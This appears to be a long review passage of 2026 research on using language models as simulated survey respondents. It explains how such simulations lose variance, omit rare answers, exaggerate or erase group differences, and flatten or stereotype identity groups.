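Drawing answers at random restores the disagreement only if the model's probabilities are right. Suppose 60% of the first group and 40% of the second would answer yes. If the model assigns those probabilities, random draws reproduce both groups. If it assigns 90% and 10%, the draws show a gap of 80 points instead of 20. Running the simulation more times doesn't correct this error, because it only estimates the model's percentages more precisely.

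Raising the temperature is not a general solution either. A temperature of about 5.4 would turn a split of 90 and 10 percent into the correct 60 and 40. On another question, where the model correctly gave 97 and 3 percent, the same setting would produce 66 and 34. Researchers would need a different temperature for each question, and they would have to know how people answer in order to choose it.

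To measure how much variety repetition adds, Suchecki and Florès had GPT-5-mini answer 15 questions three times as each of 1,000 Europeans. The variation between runs equaled 12% of the variation among real people that the personas did not explain. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, its usual random number, it returned 37 in 52% of calls. Asking it to work through a sampling procedure step by step did not help, because the procedure required a random number.

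### Options that nobody chooses

Minority answers can become so rare in simulated surveys that no simulated respondent gives them. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, studied this with questions that let people tick several options. The main analysis covered Americans' media use, recent events in Americans' lives and the issues that Germans consider most important. Three to five models answered each question as up to 500 simulated respondents, each described by four demographic traits. In 66 of the 128 combinations of model and option, no simulated respondent chose the option.

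Some of the missing answers were common among people. In the American survey, 22.1% of respondents had visited an emergency room, but two of the five models produced nobody who had. Immigration was a leading concern for 23% of Germans, but two of the three models produced no simulated Germans who shared it. All three models also left out government debt, which 12% of Germans named.

This is the expected result if models give each person's most likely answer. If fewer than half of every demographic group has visited an emergency room, the most likely answer for everyone is "no", and the fifth of the population who would say "yes" is missing from the simulated responses. The prompt told the models to answer with what was "typical and plausible" for the person, which might have encouraged this, but removing the phrase did not change the number of missing options.

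Chance can explain some of the gaps. Because the descriptions used only four traits, each panel of 500 respondents had just 57 to 120 different descriptions, so it was far from a sample of 500 independent people. Only 2.5% of Americans in the survey had recently had a child, so a random group of 57 people would have about a one in four chance of including none of them. The chance that such a group would include nobody with an emergency-room visit is less than one in a million.

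Doudkin also asked the models, as the same personas, to give the likelihood of each option as a percentage. No option was then missing from the panel as a whole. This is partly automatic, because an average of percentages is above zero unless every respondent gives zero. But the percentages were also more accurate, with an average error per option of 5.3 points across nine comparisons, against 12.4 for the chosen answers, after an adjustment for the German limit of two answers. Asking the model for national percentages without any persona gave an error of 6.3. Doudkin, who has a commercial interest in synthetic panels, concludes that matching a published survey does not show that a panel simulates individuals. Leaving out rare options can even lower the usual measure of error. On the rarest third of options in a wider set of six questions, the error was 4.3 points lower for chosen answers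 than for percentages, because omitting an option that 3% of people choose adds only 3 points of error.

### Ordinary predictors lose spread too

None of this requires a language model. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a 2024 Taiwanese election study with 1,206 participants to compare three open language models with conventional supervised predictors, which learn from the answers of other people in the same survey. The language models received five demographic facts about each person and that person's answers to 28 questions, and had to predict the answers to 14 others. Among the conventional predictors, the random forest, which combines many decision trees, used the same information, while the logistic regression used only the demographic facts.

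| | Exact matches | Standard deviation relative to people's |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% | 0 |
| Logistic regression, demographics only | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Random forest | 58.3% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss (120B) | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Gemma3 (27B) | 47.6% | 0.67 |

The random forest was the most accurate but lost more spread than two of the language models. The comparison somewhat favours the language models, because their prompts also included how the whole population had answered. Answers can also vary widely without being accurate. On a scale from Taiwanese independence to unification with China, the answers of Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss varied more than people's did, but the three language models matched people's exact answers only 23% of the time on average, compared with 56% for the random forest.

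D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, explain the loss with the law of total variance. If Y is a person's answer and X the profile, then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)].

These are the between-group and within-group variance, where each profile is a group. A predictor that minimises squared error predicts the average for each profile, so its predictions have only the between-group variance.

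How much spread is lost depends on how much of the variance in people's answers the profile explains. In the European data that Suchecki and Florès used, it explained 19%. The best possible guesses from such a profile would have a standard deviation of √0.19, or 44% of the human one, and a correlation of 0.44 with people's actual answers. Random draws from the correct distribution for each profile would have the full human spread, but their correlation with the answers would be only 0.19. Stretching the best guesses until they varied as much as people's answers would keep the correlation at 0.44 but make the differences between profiles 2.3 times too large. Researchers therefore have to choose between accurate predictions of individuals and a realistic population.

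D'Ecclesiis and colleagues tested this on a 2024 Eurobarometer survey about AI, with over 10,000 working-age people from the European Union. They gave the language models detailed profiles, including occupation, political interest and trust in institutions. The results below are for general attitudes to AI, measured as the average of five answers on a scale from 1 to 4.

| | Correlation with people | Standard deviation relative to people's | Error of the average |
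|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.48 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.54 | +0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.38 | 0.85 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.78 | −0.01 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.37 | 1.33 | −0.18 |

The random forest's correlation and relative spread were similar, almost exactly as the law implies. GPT-4.1 mini predicted individuals less well than the random forest but came closer to the overall distribution of attitudes. Grok's answers varied more than people's, but their average was too low and their distribution was further from the human one than the random forest's. Changing the temperature from 0.5 to 0.2 or 1.0 made little difference for the three language models on which this was tried.

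### What language models add to the problem

Statisticians can restore the spread that a supervised predictor loses. They can measure how far its predictions fall from the answers of people outside the training data, then add random errors of the same size. If the predictor gives a probability for each option, they can instead draw answers from those probabilities, which are estimated from the same population's answers. Both methods need human answers to the question at hand, which simulated respondents are supposed to make unnecessary.

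Language models already sample their answers at random, yet the samples often repeat the typical answer. This repetition is the part of the failure most specific to language models, and post-training makes it worse. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their human size, while the post-trained versions roughly doubled them. Safety training that teaches a model to refuse requests does not seem to be the cause. When Ku and colleagues disabled refusal behaviour in their three models, the relative spread rose slightly in one, from 0.85 to 0.90, and fell in the other two, including a drop from 0.67 to 0.45 in Gemma3.

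Language models also depart from the best guess, which is the average answer for each profile. Guessing that average would keep the variation between personas at its human level, 19% of the total variance in people's answers. In the simulations by Suchecki and Florès, this variation was 62% of the total human variance for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini. On whether children should learn obedience, the variation between personas exceeded the total human variance by about a fifth in both models. A simulated sample can therefore have more total spread than the public even though simulated people with the same profile agree far too much. Exaggerating the differences between personas did not make the answers more accurate, since their correlation with the matched individuals' answers was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini, well below the 0.44 that the best guesses would reach.

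Finally, a supervised predictor gets the average right because it learns from human answers to the same question, whereas a language model's answers can be too high or too low across all respondents. In the Eurobarometer study, the four models' average answers about specific uses of AI at work were 0.26 to 0.69 points too low on the four-point scale. Suchecki and Florès found average errors of about half a human standard deviation, and their two models sometimes erred in opposite directions. On whether most people can be trusted, Gemini's answers were 0.56 standard deviations too distrustful and GPT-5-mini's were 0.49 too trusting, so a correction fitted to one model would have made the other's answers less accurate.

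## Survey tests of 2026: group differences exaggerated or erased

People often simulate respondents to learn how groups differ, for example whether poorer patients find it harder to see a doctor or which voters distrust banks. In 2026, several teams tested newer models on such comparisons and found that they exaggerated the differences on some questions and gave every group nearly the same answer on others.

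### The survey average as a baseline

In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) prompted three leading models to answer as groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment, then compared the results with those groups' real answers in ten recent surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The models were less accurate than the constant-guess baseline, which for groups is the average answer of the whole survey and contains no information about how groups differ.

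A correlation can completely hide this kind of failure. Suppose three groups of equal size answer a question, and 40 percent of the first, 50 percent of the second and 60 percent of the third say yes. The table compares two invented simulations with the survey average.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Correlation with people | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | 60% | | |
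| Simulation with gaps three times too wide | 20% | 50% | 80% | 1 | 13 points |
| Simulation 15 points too high | 55% | 65% | 75% | 1 | 15 points |
| Survey average for every group | 50% | 50% | 50% | undefined | 7 points |

Both simulations have a perfect correlation but about twice the error of the constant guess, because correlation ignores the overall level of the answers and the size of the gaps. If a simulation gets the overall average right but multiplies each group's distance from it by k, its error is |k − 1| times that distance. The constant guess has an error equal to that distance, so the simulation does worse once k exceeds 2. Gaps that are too narrow never make it do worse. A simulation with a larger error than the constant guess must therefore have stretched some gaps more than twofold, reversed some, or missed the overall average.

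The baseline has the advantage of using the real average, which nobody knows for a new question. Some of the models' deficit may come from getting that average wrong. But Ratto also found that the models rarely reproduced which groups differed most, so wrong averages cannot explain the whole deficit.

The errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The three models also distorted groups in different ways, sometimes even for the same group on the same question. Suchecki and Florès describe a similar pattern that Boelaert and colleagues reported in 2025 and called "machine bias". A model's answers on a topic lean strongly one way and vary little, and the direction changes unpredictably between topics.

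### Segments that exist only in the simulation

*When Synthetic Users Fail*, by a team from the Stevens Institute of Technology and the University of Massachusetts Boston, examines how such errors would affect a company or campaign choosing whom to target. The team took ten questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B answered each question in the role of about 100 of the participants, described by traits such as age, sex and education. For every question and trait, the team measured the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring segments and noted which segment scored highest.

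With one answer per simulated person, the median gap between groups was 1.3 to 4.1 times the human one on the American survey, depending on the model, and 2.0 to 4.7 times on the international one. For Sonnet, the most capable of the four models, it was 2.3 and 2.5 times the human gap. Sonnet picked the wrong top segment in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. In 28% of the international comparisons, it produced a gap of at least 25 points where people differed by 10 or less. That figure reached 41% for two of the other models.

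The simulation exaggerated political differences in trust in banks. Among Americans, the share with a great deal of confidence in the people who run banks ranges from 13% to 24% across seven political categories, and political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in answers. In the simulated answers, they explained up to 67%. The simulation also exaggerated educational differences in views on whether the government or people themselves should be responsible for providing for everyone. Education levels differed by less than 5 points among real respondents and by 74 points in the simulation.

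The medians probably overstate the problem, because the human gaps come from the full surveys and the simulated ones from about 100 respondents per question. In small samples, chance alone creates a gap between the highest and lowest segments. If seven segments of 14 people all had a true share of 50%, the expected gap would still be about 36 points. The comparison of countries is even weaker, since 100 respondents spread over 63 countries would average fewer than two per country. But chance cannot explain the largest errors. For the question about government responsibility, the 95% interval around the simulated gap ran from 60 to 86 points.

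The team's test of individual accuracy does not depend on these gaps. The baseline was a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar traits.

| Correct answers | General Social Survey | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% |
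| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% |

A logistic regression on the same traits reached 62.2% on the American questions. Exact matches are hard to get on the ten-point scales common in the World Values Survey, but the models also did worse than the lookup table when the team gave credit for near misses.

### Digital twins of Pew's panel

A fuller description of each person might reduce such errors. Pew Research Center, whose polls supplied the questions for OpinionQA, tried this with digital twins of its own survey panel. According to *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026), a language model received each panelist's demographic profile and earlier answers, then completed new questionnaires as that person.

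In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and five colleagues at Pew (2026) concluded that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A separate chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Both errors would occur if each twin gave the most likely answer for its profile.

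Wang and colleagues also simulated Pew panelists from their profiles and earlier answers, but found the opposite error. They used 1,000 people and 63 questions from a Pew survey on economic inequality, and 1,513 Americans and 27 questions from an international survey on national identity. Each prompt included up to 15 demographic facts and eight of the person's other answers. Eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters answered both surveys, and GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 answered only the Pew questions.

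The team selected pairs of groups whose real answers differed clearly and by at least 5 points, which gave 1,281 differences in the Pew data. A model reproduced a difference if its answers for the two groups also differed clearly, by at least 5 points and in the same direction. For comparison, the team fitted a regression to other panelists' answers to the same question, using the same profile and earlier answers that the model had.

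| Pew data | Median open model | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Differences reproduced | 42% | 82% |
| Typical size of a difference relative to people's | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Differences so small that the groups would appear alike | 30% | 8% |

The regression shows that the prompts contained enough information to recover most of the differences. But it cannot replace a simulation, because it needs human answers to the question. The best language models reproduced about 60% of the differences.

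### Why the studies disagree

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams looked at different comparisons. Wang and colleagues started from real differences among people, so they could count the differences that disappeared but not the ones a model invented. *When Synthetic Users Fail* covers many comparisons in which people hardly differ, so even a modest simulated gap is several times the human one, for example when a real difference of 5 points becomes 15. A model that assigns differences to the wrong questions would fail both tests, because it would erase real differences and exaggerate small ones.

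The subjects differ too. The most extreme exaggerations in the American data involved political views, while Wang and colleagues found the greatest losses for religion and ethnic origin. The choice of model matters less, since both studies included Llama 3.1 8B.

Larger models did better in one study and worse in the other. Wang and colleagues found that, in five families of open models, the larger version reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the real differences between groups than the smaller one. But on the World Values Survey, the larger Llama model exaggerated the influence of demographic traits far more than the smaller one did. Both results would make sense if larger models respond more strongly to the profile, since a stronger response would reproduce some real differences and exaggerate others.

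To test how much the models relied on demographic profiles, Wang and colleagues gave each simulated respondent a real person's earlier answers but the profile of another person chosen at random. Among real panelists, those with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. In the median model, the difference was 51 points when the simulated answers were grouped by the incomes stated in the prompts, and 2 points when they were grouped by the panelists' actual incomes.

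The models had therefore answered largely from the label, even though the earlier answers belonged to someone else. The regression also followed the label, but it relied more on the earlier answers than the models did. With the swapped profiles, it still reproduced 27% of the differences between the panelists' actual groups, compared with 12% for the median model. This weakens the common practice of checking simulated samples for well-known group differences, because a model can pass that check without using the individual answers in its prompts.

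Labels can also create differences that people do not show. *Plausible but Not Valid* changed one demographic fact at a time and found that models' answers changed with every fact in the profile, including facts that had no such effect in the human data.

### Money, attitudes and access to services

A label predicts people's answers well on some questions and poorly on others. Wang and colleagues divided the Pew questions into those about people's own circumstances, such as debts and savings, and those about attitudes, such as views on what the government should do about inequality.

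| Differences reproduced | Median open model | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | 76% | 92% |
| Attitudes | 22% | 77% |
| Circumstances, at least 20 points apart | 92% | 99% |
| Attitudes, at least 20 points apart | 34% | 94% |

Black panelists were 20 points less likely than White ones to say that reducing economic inequality should not be a federal priority, but seven of the eleven open models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for ensuring an adequate retirement income, but in seven models atheists were more likely to say so. In the survey on national identity, Americans of Mexican origin cared more than those of English origin about having American ancestry, but six models would have led a researcher to conclude that they cared less.

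Wang and colleagues suggest that the models keep financial differences because income, age and education largely predict them, whereas people in the same group often hold very different attitudes. This explanation fits most of their results, but their division of the questions was exploratory.

Ratto, by contrast, found that models erased group differences in reports of access to services and other lived experience. The results may differ because a short demographic profile is more informative about owning shares than about access to services. A high income largely explains why someone has an investment account, but whether they can get a medical appointment may also depend on local clinics, insurance, transport and working hours, which the profile leaves out.

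Giving only the most likely answer may also hide the difference. In a hypothetical survey where 95% of richer people and 80% of poorer people could see a doctor when they needed one, a simulation that gave only the most likely answers would show no problem with access, although one in five of the poorer people could not see a doctor. Ratto did not test this explanation, but it would also help explain why the errors were larger for disadvantaged groups. On other questions, the same models exaggerated differences by education, sex, and race or ethnicity.

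*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared a model's predicted answers to new survey questions with the answers people later gave. One question asked how long people kept their windows open. The simulated answers showed almost no difference between city and county residents (0.07 standard deviations), but city residents actually kept their windows open longer, by 0.41 standard deviations. The model also predicted that Black respondents would keep their windows open for a shorter time than White respondents, by 0.41 standard deviations, when the real difference was 0.11 in the other direction. The researchers suggest that access to air conditioning may have played a part.

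### Republicans and rare combinations

The large errors for Republicans in Pew's test also appear across a much wider range of models. In the draft paper *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) used about 30 models to simulate the participants in the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 17,000 Americans. For 30 policy questions from the survey, they compared the simulated share supporting each policy with the real share. Every model had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats. The table gives the errors of five models in percentage points.

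| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 8.4 | 14.7 | 24.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |

Shor and colleagues attribute much of this to partisan stereotypes, because the models relied heavily on party and used other traits much less accurately. The researchers also used all 30 answers to place each person on a left-to-right scale. Simulated Democrats and Republicans were further apart on this scale than real ones in 26 of 27 models. The gap exceeded the real one by a median of 120% among small models and about 260% among large and cloud-based ones. Some of this excess may arise because a simulated person's answers are too consistent with one another, which pushes that person towards one end of the scale.

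Advocates of simulated respondents often suggest using them for hard-to-reach groups. Shor and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the same model family whose simulated Black Republicans Bisbee et al. had found especially extreme. Only 121 of the 17,673 participants were Black Republicans.

| Group | Participants | Median error | Issues with the correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 9.1 points | 27 of 30 |
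| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 15.5 points | 27 of 30 |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 28.8 points | 25 of 30 |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 27.3 points | 15 of 30 |

The draft concludes that accuracy falls substantially for rarer groups, but the evidence is mixed. The median error for Black Republicans was no larger than for White Republicans, so party accounts for most of the error. But the simulation picked the wrong majority on half of the issues, which is no better than chance. With 121 respondents, though, the human share on an evenly divided issue has a margin of error of about 9 points, so some of the human majorities are uncertain. The results show that GPT-3.5 Turbo was a poor guide to what Black Republicans think, but they don't establish whether the rarity of the combination was the cause.

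### The order of the facts

Shor and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the facts about 200 participants in 100 random orders, without changing the wording. Support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41% across the orders. The most stable result, for increasing border patrols, still ranged from 32% to 38%.

The extremes of 100 runs make the problem look worse than it usually is. The standard deviation between orders was about 2 points for most issues and never more than 4. Some of that variation could come from randomness in the model's answers, and the draft does not compare the results with repeated runs in the same order.

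*When Synthetic Users Fail* includes such a comparison for other prompt changes that should not affect the answers. Repeating an identical prompt from the American survey changed 1.1% of Sonnet's answers and 2.6% of Haiku's. Reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10% for both models, and rewriting the list of traits as a sentence changed about 9%. The order and layout of a prompt can therefore change answers much more often than random variation does, even in newer models.

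### Where the models did well

Models were much better at estimating how a whole population divides. *When Synthetic Users Fail* asked models for the probability of each answer instead of a single answer, and the pooled results on the American survey came close to the human distribution. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the distance fell from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023. The method needs a model that can follow the format, since 85% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies on the World Values Survey were unusable. Demographic traits also still had too much influence on the answers.

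On policy questions, the models also predicted individuals' answers better than a constant guess, which gives everyone the majority answer. In the study by Shor and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku matched 72% of people's answers, compared with about 57% for the constant guess. That guess ignores party, so a simple prediction from party might have done as well as the model. Some models' confidence ratings also helped identify their more accurate answers. Exaone 3.5, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG, made 27% fewer errors than the constant guess overall and 57% fewer on the answers it rated as high-confidence.

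In the Pew data that Wang and colleagues used, the models reproduced differences by income best, typically at 0.71 times the size of the human difference. All eleven open models reproduced the income difference in who has a retirement account. Suchecki and Florès cite a study by Chen and colleagues (2026) that compared models with 67,201 people in 74 countries. The models recovered most of the demographic patterns in people's preferences, but only about half of the cultural ones.

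A rough ranking may be enough for planning a questionnaire. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, the ranking of 22 candidate questions by their simulated averages correlated at 0.71 with the human ranking. For three of the four group comparisons tested, the simulations also predicted which questions would separate the groups, and in which direction. That could help a researcher choose which questions to ask people, although the windows example shows how wrong the prediction for a single question can be.

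## Open-ended answers: how models speak for identity groups

None of the simulated Americans in Doudkin's study had recently married, had a child or been the victim of a crime. Researchers can find such gaps with a multiple-choice survey, but they need answers in people's own words to tell whether a model would describe a marriage or a crime the way people who have been through one do. For *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) collected such answers from thousands of Americans and compared them with text that four models wrote on behalf of the same identity groups.

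### Insiders, outsiders and models

The team recruited 3,200 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, race and gender together, age or disability. For each identity, 100 people who had it (insiders) answered as themselves, and 100 people who did not (outsiders) answered as they thought a member of the group would.

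The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and two open models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. Wizard Vicuna's developer had removed moralising replies from its training conversations, so the team used it to check whether safety training caused the results. In July and August 2023, the team told each model to speak as a member of an identity group, such as a Black woman living in America, and collected 100 answers to every question.

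One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Others asked for thoughts on political subjects such as immigration or healthcare. For each type of identity, the team picked the two subjects on which that identity made the most difference to answers in a large election survey. People and models also did annotation tasks, in which they put a complaint in a more positive light or explained whether a message was offensive.

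### Closer to outsiders than to insiders

To test whether a model's answers were more like those of insiders or outsiders, the team first deleted words that named the identity, so that a phrase like "as a woman" could not produce a match by itself. They then converted all the answers to embeddings. For each model answer, they found the most similar insider and outsider answers, and tested whether one distance was smaller on average. They repeated the comparison with five other measures, based on average distances, shared words and the position of each answer on a five-point scale.

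The table shows how often the models' answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders. Each comparison applies one measure to one model's answers to one question.

| Identity in the prompt | Life as a member of the group | Political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

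The models' answers to the political questions also resembled those of outsiders in just over half of the comparisons for women and for Generation Z. This pattern did not appear in the annotation tasks, probably because the answers hardly differed between identities.

For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", as if poor eyesight were the main influence on such a person's politics. The models also exaggerated how hard life was for members of racial groups. Outsiders tended to think it was harder than the members did, and the models' answers made it seem harder still. GPT-4 exaggerated more for White men and women than for Black men and women.

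The evidence is weaker than it appears from the counts. All six measures use the same answers, so they are not independent tests. For many identities, insiders and outsiders did not differ significantly from each other, so being "closer to outsiders" is a small distinction. Some participants had also probably used a chatbot. One researcher read eight sets of 100 answers and suspected chatbot use in eight answers by outsiders writing as women and none by women. For non-binary people, the researcher suspected it in six answers by outsiders and two by insiders. The team kept these answers. A few of them could distort the measures based on the most similar human answer, because a chatbot's text is likely to resemble a model's, but they would hardly change the averages over all 100.

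### Less variety than people

The second part of the study compared how varied the models' and insiders' answers were. The team measured the share of words and word pairs that were rare in the other answers, the average distance between embeddings, the total variance of the embeddings, and how many of the five points on the scale appeared at least once. The models' answers varied less than the insiders' on nearly every measure, for every model and identity. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points.

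This result is more consistent than the one about outsiders, although the two embedding measures are almost the same. If all embeddings have length 1, the average cosine distance between pairs equals the total variance.

The models' answers varied less than people's within an identity group but differed more between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* later found similarly exaggerated differences between groups in survey answers. When answering as a non-binary person, a model typically described how hard it is when others ignore one's pronouns. Non-binary participants gave more varied accounts, and one participant used both "he" and "they".

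The model had the same one-line description each time, but the description left the woman's age, party and everything else open. A model that had learned how women differ could therefore vary these traits from one answer to the next, as they vary among 100 people.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) later found similar results by asking people and language models how drone operators should handle their data. The models' answers were more alike than the humans', with an average similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.35. Some of the similarity may come from length, because the typical model answer covered four themes and the typical human answer one, and answers that each cover several themes are more likely to overlap. Humans were also nearly three times as likely as models to want their data deleted.

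### What the training text leaves out

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson trace both problems to how developers train language models. They argue that online text rarely identifies its author's race, gender or disability, and that when a text does mention an identity, its author may not belong to that group. A model that learns what usually follows "a blind person" therefore learns a mixture of what blind people write and what others write about them. The researchers suspect that most of the mixture comes from outsiders for White people, who seldom mention their own race, and for non-binary people and people with impaired vision, whom others often discuss.

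*AboutMe* (2024), a study of pages on which website owners describe themselves, supports the premise. It did not analyse race and gender, partly because even these pages seldom state them. But the premise alone does not prove that outsiders' text caused the resemblance. Outsiders may write in general terms when they imagine someone else's life, and a model may do the same regardless of whose text it learned from.

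The explanation for the loss of variety is less convincing. The team argues that the usual training objective, cross-entropy, rewards likely text and so discourages a wide range of answers. Cross-entropy penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose 60% of the texts continue with "yes" and 40% with "no", and the model gives "yes" a probability of q. The average penalty is

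−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

The cross-entropy loss is 0.67 when q is 0.6 and 1.85 when q is 0.99. A model therefore does best by keeping the minority answer at its true frequency, and much worse by dropping it. Training with cross-entropy removes variety only if the training text has little of it.

Post-training often supplies such text. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through its stages of training. The researchers generated 16 outputs for each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The two fully post-trained versions kept 38% and 34% of the base model's diversity. A version trained only on rewards, without example replies or preferences, kept 93%.

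The narrow range of training examples seems to matter most. Olmo 3 lost 62% of its diversity after training on replies from two other models, but the loss shrank to 38% when the developers trained that version further on replies from a wider range of sources. Learning from examples normally uses cross-entropy, so the training objective was probably the same both times. On tasks with correct answers, some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes, but this can't explain a loss of diversity on opinion surveys, which have no wrong answers.

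*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Larger base models were no less diverse than smaller ones, but among post-trained models, the larger ones were less diverse. More post-training examples reduced diversity further. Human ratings can also reduce it, because raters tend to prefer typical replies even when the alternatives are equally correct. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can bring a model's diversity closer to the target's, whether the model started with too little or too much.

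Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested no base models, so their experiment could not separate these causes. They predicted that newer models would still have both problems as long as developers trained them the same way. The prediction still seems reasonable for missing author identities, but the lack of variety depends more on developers' post-training choices.

### Names and interview formats

Because authors often sign their work, prompting a model with a name instead of a label such as "Black man" may lead it to draw on text written by Black men rather than text about them. The team tested this with eight names, including Darnell Pierre and Emily Miller. When models answered as Black men or women, names usually moved the answers partway toward those of people in the group, except when Llama 2 answered as Black men. Names helped less for White men and women.

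Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, ran a broader test with five open models and 15 combinations of race and gender. They gave the identity as a label or as a title and surname, and sometimes presented it as an earlier answer in an interview. The models then wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles as that persona. The researchers counted words that appeared significantly more often for a group than for White or male personas, such as "resilience" for Black personas and "heritage" for most other non-White personas. Names and the interview format each reduced the number of these words and generally made the texts more varied. Non-binary personas had the least varied descriptions.

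When asked in English to think of a Hispanic person, OLMo-2 32B wrote 99% of the self-descriptions in another language. When the prompt used a surname instead of the label "Hispanic", the model wrote all of them in English.

Portraits with fewer stereotyped words are not necessarily more accurate, and Lutz and colleagues had no human self-descriptions to compare them with. They did compare the models' survey answers with those of real Americans. In the best-performing model, the interview format reduced the average distance between the two from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt used labels. When it used surnames, the distance was 0.14 in every format. Names also carry information the researcher did not intend. One model described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", a name meant to suggest a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris.

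### Temperature and other sources of variety

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tried to restore variety by raising GPT-4's temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 and 1.4. At 1.4, its answers became nonsense. They contained more rare words and word pairs than people's answers, but still varied less on the other three measures.

Word counts can be a misleading measure of diversity even when the text makes sense. In Karouzos and colleagues' story-writing task, post-training raised one version's score for varied wording from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Asking for variety doesn't reliably help either. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), simulated members of the same party agreed too much, and instructions to be diverse did not correct this.

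Researchers who only want many different ideas may not need identity labels. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson asked the models three open-ended questions, including what harm an app for renting other people's personalities might do. They compared identity labels with political leanings, personality types, star signs and short invented biographies with details such as a cat named George. Every model could reach its widest range of answers without labels for race, gender, age or disability. The biographies usually produced the most variety, though partly because the models repeated details from them.

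### When a difference becomes a harm

In the experiments, the models' text resembled outsiders' accounts for some groups and varied too little for nearly all. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue on historical and moral grounds, not from the experiments, that both patterns are harmful. They point out that parents and carers have often spoken for autistic people, favouring medical treatment over the accommodations that many autistic people want, and that researchers have blindfolded sighted people to stand in for blind people. In their view, using a model that gives an outsider's account of a group repeats this practice, and using one that makes the group's members sound alike repeats a long habit of treating marginalised people as interchangeable. They also worry that prompting by identity encourages people to believe that race or gender determines how a person thinks.

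The seriousness of the harm depends on more than the measurements. On the question about life as a member of the group, the models resembled outsiders most consistently for White people, but the team is more concerned about non-binary people and people with impaired vision, because they have so often been excluded. The team also objects that even a perfectly accurate simulation would leave the people themselves out of the research. Someone could accept all the measurements and still reject this objection, for example because a study would otherwise expose participants to distressing material, which the team accepts can be a reason to use a model.

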